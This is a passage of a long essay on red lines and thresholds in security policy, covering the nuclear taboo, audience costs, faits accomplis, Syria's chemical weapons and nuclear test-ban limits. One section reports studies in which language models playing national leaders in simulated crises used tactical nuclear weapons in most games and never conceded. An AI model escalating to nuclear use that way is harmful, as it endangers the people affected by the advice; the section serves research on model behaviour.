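The war in Ukraine has made nuclear weapons more popular as a deterrent. Onderco's *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found them much more favourable to nuclear deterrence the second time. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, and South Korea's president briefly suggested that his country should build its own bomb. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* concludes that many threatened governments have learned to rely more on nuclear deterrence. This does not amount to support for using nuclear weapons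 first, but it does mean that more of them could be involved in a crisis.

Scholars disagree about what this means for the taboo. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, argues from the survey evidence that the taboo isn't real and that governments need stronger checks on the decision to launch. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* makes the opposite case. In June 2026, *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* still described direct evidence of erosion as lacking. To gather some, the study repeated pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 people and ran paired versions in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India.

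### Language models in simulated crises

Language models learn from human writing about war, so one might expect them to pick up the taboo. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, report very different results.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw each step's description but not its number. They fired tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

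All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, twice because a random "accident" in the simulation had escalated a less extreme choice. Payne interprets this to mean that the models recognise a boundary but put it at total annihilation, far above the first use of a nuclear weapon. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

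Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 written scenarios about escalation, each with a fixed list of options. They asked every question five times and varied which country the model was advising. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. They gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions.

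The difference in design probably explains most of the gap. Payne's models often faced the decision after firing warning shots, losing territory and running out of time, while a model that answers a single question has no such history. Payne's prompts also gave one side a risk-tolerant leader and told some players that the opportunity might not come again. Without human players in the same crises, it is hard to say how much of the 95% is specific to the models. The contrast resembles the one between YouGov's plain question and Sagan and Valentino's scenario of a war with Iran. People and models both reject nuclear use in general but justify it when a scenario gives them reasons to.

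### How willingness and restraint can coexist

Most people hold views about nuclear weapons that look inconsistent. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. It also cites a survey in which 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate the weapons by treaty. Someone can want a world without nuclear weapons and still want to keep them while others have them. Some support for nuclear use is also consistent with the taboo, which concerns first use. In YouGov's poll, for example, 62% of Americans would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack.

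The scenarios are also unlike anything a president has faced. They offer one decisive strike with known results, and they usually leave out appeals from allies against it, such as Attlee's in 1950. Leaders have rarely had a nuclear option that promised a large advantage with known drawbacks, so a public that would approve of nuclear use in such a case may never have had the chance to do so.

The surveys may also measure the wrong thing. Private attitudes are a fair test of a taboo, which depends on people finding nuclear use abhorrent, but not of a convention, which depends on what each government expects the others to do. A leader who feels no revulsion may still hold back because he expects allies to desert him and rivals to stop observing the old limits. Dulles felt little revulsion, yet he knew that others would react to an atomic bomb in a way they wouldn't react to an equally destructive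 raid. If this is right, the category could continue to restrain governments for some time after many citizens had stopped believing in it. But it would then depend on each government continuing to think that the others care, and a single use that met with a mild response could change their minds.

### What one unbroken record can't show

The length of the record is less reassuring than it seems, because it is compatible with an annual risk of nuclear use as high as 2%. If the chance of use has been the same every year, *r*, the probability of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without any is (1 − *r*)⁸¹. That is 44% if *r* is 1%, 19% if *r* is 2%, and about 8% if *r* is 3%. An annual risk of 2% would make nuclear use more likely than not over the next 35 years.

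Payne raises the related problem of survivorship bias. Scholars can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, and the taboo may never have been under enough pressure to break.

The record is even weaker evidence about causes. Deterrence, habit, self-interest and moral revulsion all predict that the weapons will go unused most of the time, so each year without nuclear use supports all four explanations. The cases also aren't independent. Johnson held back partly because nuclear weapons had gone unused for 19 years, and each later leader inherited a longer record. Historians can learn more from what officials said in private, which is fairly good evidence that some of them felt a restraint they would rather not have had. It doesn't show that the restraint was decisive in any one crisis.

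Scholars would learn more about the taboo's strength from another use of nuclear weapons in war than from another decade of restraint. Schelling wondered whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Nixon had used it in Vietnam. The horror of Hiroshima might have returned with even more force. Or the weapons might have seemed effective, even merciful, and the Soviet Union might have used them in Afghanistan.

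## Red lines as public commitments

The nuclear taboo took years of protest and habit to form, but a government can set a limit more quickly by declaring one. On 29 June 2006, as North Korea prepared to test a long-range missile, President George W. Bush declared that a launch would be "unacceptable". North Korea launched the missile on 4 July. In October it tested a nuclear weapon, although Bush had warned a year earlier that the United States would not tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) points out that the United States has tolerated North Korea's nuclear weapons ever since.

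### The parts of a red line

A red line has four parts: a forbidden act, an audience, a response and a means of detecting a breach. Bush's line on the missile test was clear about the act, and a launch is hard to hide. The main audience was the North Korean government, though Japan, South Korea and American voters were listening too. The response was the weak part, because Bush called a launch "unacceptable" without saying what the United States would do about it, so North Korea had to guess the consequences.

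A government that knows how it wants to respond to a crossed red line may still lack the legal right to do so. *Crossing the Red Line* argues that international law limits which lines states can draw and what they can do when someone crosses one. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and any of the five permanent members can veto that approval.

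Some red lines limit only what the speaker will do or accept. Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's Red Lines* (2026) describes Ukraine's red lines as the minimum conditions for its survival as a sovereign state, not bargaining positions. AI companies also make promises about their own conduct. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

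Red lines that threaten someone else also bind the speaker. A government that says "if you use gas, we will bomb your airfields" has made a promise that it may not want to keep when the time comes. It has also assured the other side that it won't bomb the airfields if no gas is used. Womack, in *Contra Schelling*, includes this assurance among the things that coercion needs. A regime that expects to be bombed either way has no reason to hold back.

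### How declaring a line commits the speaker

In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, after learning that the missiles were there, he told his advisers he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would now increase the risks.

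The political scientist James Fearon developed a theory of this kind of predicament in 1994. In his model, two governments in a public crisis can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer it continues, the more voters or rival politicians punish a leader who makes a stand and then backs down. Fearon called these penalties audience costs. A government that cares little about the dispute will usually back down early, while the penalty is small, so one that holds out gives its opponent some reason to think it will fight. Fearon thought democracies might find it easier to send this signal. But if both governments hold out too long, each may prefer war to backing down.

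A small calculation shows why a category should commit a government more firmly than a graded threat does. Suppose that carrying out a threat would cost a government *K* more than it would gain, and that its audience would impose a penalty *A* on it for breaking its word. Let *s* be the probability that the audience decides it has broken its word. The government carries out the threat if

*sA* > *K*.

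If *K* is 6 and *A* is 10, a government does better to respond than to back down only if *s* is above 0.6. If it has promised to respond to the use of gas, and everyone has seen the victims, *s* is close to 1. But a government that has promised to respond once the harm is bad enough can always say that things are not yet that bad. If that excuse would fail only 30% of the time, *s* is 0.3 and the government does better to back down.

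American statements about Iran in 2021 included both clear and vague threats. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) quotes President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office. It also quotes his envoy Robert Malley, who said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's programme came "too close for comfort". An Iranian bomb would clearly have broken Biden's promise, but only the administration could say when the programme had come too close.

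### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

In an experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007, more than 1,000 American adults read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to send troops but did not send them. The outcome for the invaded country was the same in both, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat.

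In later experiments, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that only part of the president's penalty was for going back on the threat, and the rest was for threatening force in the first place. Tomz's comparison combines the two, so it overstates how much a threat commits a leader to carrying it out.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argue that leaders usually avoid threats that would trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier statement. However, the historical record can't settle the matter, because leaders who fear audience costs will avoid situations where they would incur them.

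Foreign governments are the other audience for a red line. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth, argues that a threat is credible if the country making it has the power and the interest to carry it out, even if that country has bluffed before. President Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam partly to reassure allies, but according to War on the Rocks, Harold Wilson and Charles de Gaulle were privately urging him not to escalate. However, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that have backed down are more likely to face new challenges.

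The evidence supports a modest version of the commitment argument. A clear red line makes it easier to see when a government backs down, but backing down visibly damages the government politically only if the people watching wanted it to follow through.

### How challengers get round a line

An opponent can often get what it wants without testing the commitment directly. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, imagines an armed criminal who wants a rich man's wallet. He can shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The third method is a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side takes hoping the other will let it go. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is an example.

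Altman (2015) reports in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that states have gained territory far more often by seizing it in a fait accompli than by demanding it. Islands are common targets. His 2018 slides list 36 attempts to seize them since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases.

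Altman identifies four weaknesses that make a red line easier to get round.

| The line is | What a challenger can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Go slightly over it, since the next point looks much the same | Enriching uranium to 21% when the limit is 20% |
| Imprecise | Exploit disagreement about what it covers | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and suggested that an untested, unannounced bomb would not count |
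| Incomplete | Reach the same goal by a route it doesn't cover | Enriching uranium when the line forbids only separating plutonium |
| Unverifiable | Cross it in secret, or deny having done so | Assembling a bomb in a hidden workshop |

Two thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. Altman finds that such grabs were less likely to lead to war. This fits his theory, but neighbours with unclear borders already have something to fight over, so some of those grabs might have happened wherever the line was. A writer in War on the Rocks doubts that America's adversaries have much of a plan to use faits accomplis against the country.

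A red line drawn at a natural break is not arbitrary, but it may still have the other three weaknesses. "No nuclear weapons" is such a line, yet a government can still build one in secret. Altman therefore trusts clear declarations less than tripwires, which are troops stationed where an attacker would have to fight them. The small Western garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for Washington to stay out. However, sending the troops can itself provoke a crisis.

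Berlin also shows that the most important line in a crisis may be one that nobody has declared. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western part of the city, which left the Western powers to fire first if they wanted to force them open. They flew supplies in instead. The Soviets could then stop the supplies only by shooting down unarmed planes, and they chose not to.

### Salami tactics

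A challenger can also advance in steps, each too small to trigger the response that the whole advance would. *Salami Tactics* (2021) treats this as a series of small faits accomplis and lists five conditions that favour it: retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, each grab is easy, there is more to gain, and the challenger can calm fears that it will come back for more.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses the example of a child to show how small steps can erode a limit. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it. He then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Soon he is wading, and before long his parents are asking him not to swim out of sight. No step was much worse than what they had just allowed.

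The cutoff of 10,000 deaths discussed earlier broke down without anyone challenging it. With a red line, a challenger applies pressure, and even a single government with perfect information can back down.

Iran's enrichment programme followed this pattern. The 2015 nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67%. After the United States left the deal, Iran raised enrichment to about 4.5% in 2019, then to 20% and 60% in 2021. Brewer and Miller estimated at the end of 2021 that Iran could probably make enough material for a bomb in a month. The United States did not attack when Iran took any of these steps. It bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025, after Iran had built up a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

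Although taking territory slice by slice is a famous tactic, Altman's data include only a few clear peacetime cases since 1918, such as Germany's gains in the 1930s and the slow occupation of the Spratly Islands by several countries. Perhaps the first slice usually alerts the victim. A ban on a whole category, such as poison gas, should alert the victim sooner, because even the first shell breaks the rule.

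### Syria from 2012 to 2018

In August 2012, President Obama told a reporter that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria would be a red line and would change his "calculus". He did not say how much movement or use would cross the line, or what he would do in response. Yet much of the press and many governments took the line to be any use of chemical weapons. Schelling's theory predicts this, since there is no obvious place to stop between none and "a whole bunch".

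Signs of small chemical attacks appeared within months. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* describes how evidence of sarin, a nerve agent, drew attention back to Obama's statement. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin several times on a small scale and killed perhaps 100 to 150 people. The administration promised the rebels more aid but did not order a strike.

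The line was open to salami tactics even though it rested on a natural break. The act either happened or it didn't, but the damage could be small or large, and a military response was risky in either case. If responding to ten deaths carries the same risk of war as responding to a thousand, a government will be tempted to hold back until the larger attack.

On 21 August, sarin rockets hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States put the dead at 1,429, but other estimates were much lower. Britain's House of Commons voted against military action on 29 August. Two days later Obama, who had seemed about to strike, said he would first ask Congress for approval, and he soon looked likely to lose the vote. In September he said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line."

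Russia then proposed a solution. An agreement of 14 September required Syria to declare its chemical weapons, admit inspectors and give up all of them by the middle of 2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared left the country in June 2014.

France had been ready to strike and found itself alone. *The Thick Red Line* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2017) argues that, whether or not American policy was wise, the United States carried it out badly and needlessly damaged relations with France. The three Western governments had warned about the same category of weapon and had tried to coordinate their policies. Each therefore knew when to consider acting, but not whether the others would win approval from their own legislatures.

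The attacks continued, often with chlorine, which has many civilian uses. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attack had come from. The next month President Macron promised an immediate response to "any use of chemical weapons".

By March 2018 Macron had narrowed his red line to proven use of chemical weapons that killed civilians. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, explains why France was hesitating. Chlorine use is harder to prove than sarin use because some of chlorine's effects look like those of an ordinary explosion. Weapons fired from the ground are harder to trace than bombs dropped from aircraft, and there is no obvious air base to hit in return. It was also unclear whether the recent chlorine attacks had killed anyone. France therefore had to make several judgements before it could say that Syria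 had crossed the line. In April an attack on the town of Douma killed more than 40 people, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

### Why chemical deaths counted for more

By the time of the Ghouta attack, the war had killed more than 100,000 people, nearly all with conventional weapons. Even the American estimate of deaths at Ghouta was less than 1.5% of that total. Three months before the attack, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) had noted that the war had already killed about as many people as died immediately at Nagasaki, and asked why the means of killing should matter more than the result.

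The chemical weapons taboo was much older than Obama's red line. Governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but they broke that promise in the First World War. In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013, also bans making and owning them, and nearly every state is a member. Tertrais defends treating chemical weapons differently from other weapons on the ground that gas harms fighters and civilians indiscriminately, but so did the barrels of explosives that Syrian helicopters were dropping on cities.

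A better argument for singling out gas is that gas attacks were rare, and leaving one unpunished might have made the next more likely. Governments had massacred people with bombs and guns in many recent wars, so punishing Syria for doing it again would not have protected an existing restraint. Johnson had reasoned in much the same way about the 19 years without nuclear use. A gas attack was also a focal point for a joint response, which no particular number of artillery deaths would have been.

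The chemical weapons taboo had failed to produce a response before. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops for years in the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The Geneva Protocol was in force and the evidence was plain, but Western governments preferred Iraq to Iran and did very little. The taboo probably made a response to Ghouta easier to organise, but governments also had to want one. Obama's public statement gave him a reason to respond that he would otherwise have lacked.

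### Was the Syrian line a failure?

Tertrais argues that the decision not to strike renewed President Bashar al-Assad's legitimacy when his government was in trouble, left the opposition feeling abandoned, helped the Islamic State to grow and lowered American standing with the Gulf states. He also reports a belief, shared by President François Hollande's team, that it encouraged Vladimir Putin to act in Ukraine.

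On the other reading, the threat achieved more than the strike would have. The limited attack Obama had planned could not safely have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the deal removed them without a strike. Altman argues, mainly from the Cuban Missile Crisis, that a government which crosses a red line fears retaliation for a short time afterwards, and that the other side can win concessions during that time by offering not to carry out its threat. On this view, Obama won a valuable concession by dropping a threat he didn't want to carry out. Even Tertrais thinks Syria would probably have used far more sarin if the West had not mobilised.

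Obama's threat clearly failed to deter Syria, which used sarin after his warning and again in 2017, after supposedly giving up its whole stock. The threat was much more effective at extracting a concession once Syria had crossed the line. The wider consequences are harder to judge. Russia had strong reasons to want Crimea, and nobody has shown that an American strike on Syria would have deterred it from annexing the peninsula.

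The case also fits poorly with the theory of audience costs. Obama's reputation did suffer among politicians and foreign-policy experts, who still bring up the red line. But polls in September 2013 showed that far more Americans opposed air strikes than supported them. Keeping his word would have hurt him at home, so making the threat in public did little to commit him to it.

### The case for leaving a line vague

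Anyone who names a forbidden act also suggests that everything short of it is allowed. Tertrais reports that critics of the Syrian line made this objection, seeing the line as a licence to use other means of terror. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, raises the same objection about Iran, where a line at 90% enrichment could imply that other nuclear activities were tolerable. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. Over the following months Iran kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20% just below the amount he was thought to mean, while installing more centrifuges. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw such a line.

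A vague line may keep an opponent further back. Suppose a challenger gains 1 for each unit of ground it takes, but ends up with −6 if it crosses the line. If it knows the line is at 5, it takes 5. If the line could be anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability, taking *x* is worth

*x*(1 − *x*/10) − 6(*x*/10),

which is highest when *x* is 2. The challenger takes less than half as much ground. But it now has a 20% chance of crossing the line by mistake, which it could avoid completely when it knew where the line was.

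In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty made groups less careful because each player could leave the others to pay for safety. But a lone challenger can't pass the risk to anyone else, so uncertainty makes it more careful.

Vague threats suit a government that can carry them out alone. France avoids clear red lines in its nuclear doctrine so that an attacker can't be sure what would trigger a nuclear response, and its president needs no partner's consent to launch. Vague threats are harder for a coalition to use, because its members are as uncertain as the enemy about when they are supposed to act.

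Russia has often used vague red lines. Wittner, in *Whose Red Lines?*, quotes Putin's warning in April 2021 that Russia would decide where its red line lay "in each specific case". Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, finds that this ambiguity spreads fear of nuclear war and helps to deter the West. But Ukraine's partners gradually sent tanks, fighter jets and longer-range missiles, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Defense Priorities warns against concluding from this that the partners can do anything they like. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, rejects the red-line metaphor because it implies that Russia has fixed limits which others must discover and respect.

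A government can also be clear about the forbidden act and vague only about the response. Kennedy did this when he named offensive missiles and warned of "the gravest issues". The NATO treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member take "such action as it deems necessary". Tertrais has advised against being vague about both the act and the response, as Obama roughly was in 2012. In data on threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000, 74% were specific about the demand and only 47% about the consequences, and the threats with specific demands succeeded more often. Governments may be clearer when they care more, so clarity may not be the only reason those threats succeeded more often.

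Leaving the response open also makes small breaches easier to punish. A government that has promised only "consequences" can answer a minor gas attack with sanctions or a single strike. If it has promised a bombing campaign, it may avoid carrying out the threat by finding reasons to doubt that the attack took place.

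## What an arbitrary threshold costs

A government can stay vague about how it will respond, but it has to be fairly clear about the limit if it wants others to act with it. Some subjects have a natural break, such as the step from no gas to some gas. When there is only a scale, somebody has to pick a number. Opponents will usually call that number arbitrary, which can mean two different things.

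### Two senses of "arbitrary"

A line may be arbitrary because the harm doesn't change sharply there, or because there is no reason to prefer it to its neighbours. A speed limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary in the first sense, since a car doing 51 is hardly more dangerous than one doing 49. It is less arbitrary in the second sense. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, ask why many European cities have a limit of 50 and not 47 or 53, and answer that 50 is a focal point. Safety and convenience rule out 100 and 10, and 50 stands out from nearby speeds because it is a round number.

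Schelling's argument about where armies stop requires only a line that stands out from the points around it. The line need not mark a natural break, but people must share a reason to prefer it. A traffic engineer's private calculation that 47 is the best speed limit would not be enough.

A natural break can also be useless as a line if nobody can find it, as in the experiments with an unknown threshold.

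### Five ways a line can do harm

The most obvious problem with an arbitrary threshold is that it will be in the wrong place for some cases. A single speed limit for every street will be too high outside a school and too low on a wide, empty road, so it allows some dangerous driving and forbids some safe driving.

Actors crowd just below a threshold because the penalty starts only there. If the speed limit is 50, a driver who would have been happy at 40 may come to treat 50 as the normal speed, while one who would prefer 60 slows to just under 50. Both then drive so close to the limit that a small error takes them over it. Iran behaved much like the second driver when it kept its stock of 20% enriched uranium just below the amount thought to be Netanyahu's red line.

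A line may also lead officials to pay less attention to harm below it than they would if they had to judge each case by its danger. Police who look for cars going above 50 have little reason to stop one doing 48 on an icy street, and if they do, the driver can reply that he broke no rule.

Restraint can collapse once someone has crossed the threshold. If the fine for speeding is the same at 55 as at 90, it gives a driver already going 55 no reason not to go faster. The effect is stronger when several actors have held back partly because the others did. An open breach removes that reason, and they may have no second threshold to fall back to.

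A speed limit can also lose credibility when officials move it. A town that raises its limit from 50 to 60 after complaints shows drivers that complaints work, and they will expect 70 next. Lowering the limit does less damage to its credibility, but it also shows that the old number wasn't special. Fear of losing credibility can keep actors from correcting a line they know is in the wrong place.

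Lines at natural breaks, such as a ban on any use of gas, are harder to move. They also suffer less from actors crowding just under the limit, because there is no amount below zero, though they can still be in the wrong place.

### How far off can a line be?

An example shows how far a line can be from the best place and still be worth using. Suppose that actors who try to follow a careful graded measure fail to cooperate 40% of the time, and that each failure causes a loss of 100. A simple line cuts the failure rate to 10%, but it is *d* units from the best place, which causes a loss of *d*² whether or not the actors cooperate. The expected loss is 40 without the line and 10 + *d*² with it, so the line is better when *d*² is less than 30, or *d* is less than about 5.5.

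More generally, if the line lowers the chance of a failure worth *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it pays when

*d* < √((*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*).

The figures are invented, but there is a reason to square the error. When the line is in the best place, the gain from loosening it slightly equals the extra harm, so small errors in either direction cause very little loss. Here an error of 1 causes a loss of 1, while an error of 5 causes a loss of 25.

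This helps to explain why a round number can beat a more accurate one. A line in exactly the right place might have a 25% chance of failure because few people remember it, giving an expected loss of 25. A round line that is 3 units off, with a 10% chance of failure, has an expected loss of 19, of which 10 comes from the risk of failure and 9 from the misplacement. But the accurate line would be better if a publicity campaign could cut its chance of failure to 15%.

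All this assumes that the harm rises smoothly. Put a cliff 2 units above the best place, where the harm jumps by 60. A line 3 units too high now costs 9 + 60 = 69, far more than the 30 it saves, while a line 3 units too low still costs only 9. Or suppose nobody knows where the cliff is, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the first 10 units above the best place. Each unit of looseness then adds 6 to the expected harm, and the line pays only if

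*d*² + 6*d* < 30.

An arbitrary threshold can be about 3.2 units too high but 5.5 units too low, so actors who suspect a cliff should err on the strict side.

The calculation also uses the same best line for every actor. If one country's best line is 2 units from the agreed one and another's is 8 units away, the agreed line may benefit the group overall but be a net loss for the second country.

### Nuclear tests: from 150 kilotons to zero

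Nuclear testing allows an unusually direct comparison, because governments have lived under a numerical limit, haggled over several smaller ones and then chosen zero.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a fairly round number, but nothing about an explosion changes at that size, and it left plenty of room for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) gives totals of 1,030 American tests and 715 Soviet ones, and hundreds of these came after 1974.

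Neither government could directly measure the size of the other's explosions. Seismologists estimate it from the strength of the shock, which also depends on the rock, so an estimate for a test near the limit could fall on either side. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty entered into force two years later. So a numerical limit could work, but the two governments took more than a decade to agree on how to measure explosions against it.

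Serious talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. Reviewing that year's negotiations for the research institute SIPRI, Arnett found that every state taking part wanted a test ban with no yield threshold. They disagreed about hydronuclear experiments, which set off a nuclear device but release very little nuclear energy. The Acronym Institute reports that the five official nuclear powers, in talks among themselves, disagreed about how large an explosion the treaty should allow.

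| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
| Britain | 40–50 kg |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons |
| France | 100–300 tons |
| China | Officially none |

The upper end of the French figure is more than 160,000 times the American one. China's real position is less certain than the table suggests, because *The CTBT and Zero Yield* (Dorsey, 2010), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, describes China as arguing for several hundred tons.

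These differences partly reflected what each country could learn from a small explosion. Critics thought American technology was good enough to gain a lot of design information from 1.8 kg. China feared that it lacked the technology for such experiments, according to the Acronym Institute, and proposed banning any weapon test that released nuclear energy. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned in 1995 that larger tests, of a few tons to tens of tons, would be valuable to a country trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Any limit would therefore favor some countries over others, and unequal payoffs had also stopped players from coordinating in the experiments with X and Y.

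Exemptions based on a test's purpose did no better. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, describes how Britain and France proposed allowing safety tests in exceptional circumstances. Outsiders could not have checked whether such a test was improving a weapon. India and Pakistan replied, in effect, that countries should scrap weapons of doubtful safety. Britain and France dropped the idea in April 1995. China wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, but 41 states joined Australia in a paper that disputed their benefits.

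In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty permanent, as part of a package that promised a complete nuclear test ban by 1996. China exploded a bomb four days later, and in June France announced up to eight more tests. Then the American defence secretary acknowledged that his government was considering allowing tests with yields as high as several hundred tons. The Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tons, which it presented as a compromise with those who had wanted a kiloton. Thomas Graham, who had led the American delegation at the May conference, argued that such a threshold would be "a serious breach of trust". The United States had not yet agreed to any limit in a new treaty, but it had led other countries to expect one close to zero, so raising it already risked losing their trust.

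In August France and the United States backed zero, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Dorsey explains that zero was appealing because a threshold "sanctions nuclear testing at some level".

This episode supports the weaker reading of premise 3, since governments that could not agree on a number did agree on zero. The evidence is confounded, though, because anger at the French tests also pushed governments toward zero, and the United States had already stopped testing in 1992 and was finding other ways to maintain its weapons. The 150-kiloton treaty also shows that two governments can agree on a number when they can talk and both want to go on testing.

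### A zero that monitors cannot see

A zero-yield limit is less exact than it sounds. Dorsey points out that the words "zero", "yield" and "threshold" don't appear in the treaty. Even idle plutonium releases energy through radioactive decay, and eight kilograms of it give off as much as a gram of TNT in about five minutes. Weapons laboratories may also compress nuclear material with explosives as long as the chain reaction dies out.

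If the reaction grows instead, the experiment is supercritical. In *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) count any such experiment as a violation, whereas Dorsey thinks states at least tacitly accept tiny yields, so that "a threshold exists in practice". The point where a reaction begins to grow is a natural break in the physics, but the harm does not rise sharply there, because an experiment just past it would release too little energy to hurt anyone outside the test chamber.

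Outsiders can't see that point. The treaty's monitoring network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Robert Floyd, who runs the organisation in charge of the network, says it can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb (Floyd 2026). A government that wanted to cheat could therefore test below that level. It might go higher by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The National Academies describe early calculations by American scientists which suggested that this could weaken the shock by a factor of 100 or more, so that a 5-kiloton explosion might look like one of 50 tonnes.

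In February 2026 the United States accused China of doing this, alleging that it had tested a weapon on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests of hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). American officials cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan and said it looked like a single explosion. Floyd replied that his network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that both were far too weak for it to determine the cause. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quoted an earlier statement of his as evidence that no test had taken place.

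On-site inspections might have helped, but the treaty allows them only after 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine have not. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira thought the non-aligned states would certainly not criticise China on the basis of American claims. An earlier American charge, against Russia in 2019, had also been hard for others to assess. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* recounts that when a reporter asked whether Russia was testing, the official who had made the claim would say only that it had the "capability". When breaches are rare and hard to detect, reports of them mainly persuade those who already trust the source.

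Suspicions like these can put the whole ban at risk. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia, though it was unclear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023 and said it would test if the United States did. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) quotes the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who warned that a new test would "erode decades of restraint" and could lead others to follow. A ban at zero leaves no room for a proportionate reply, because if the United States answered a suspected blast of a few tons with an announced one of the same size, it would still end the moratorium.

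Even so, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, even though the treaty banning such tests has never entered into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), written for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports 179 ratifications but says the great powers' voluntary moratorium is in question. The United States is trying to make small violations easier to detect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test, so that analysts can learn to recognise one.

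### Where 2 °C came from

Governments that want to limit global warming can't choose zero, because the world has already warmed. They have to pick a number.

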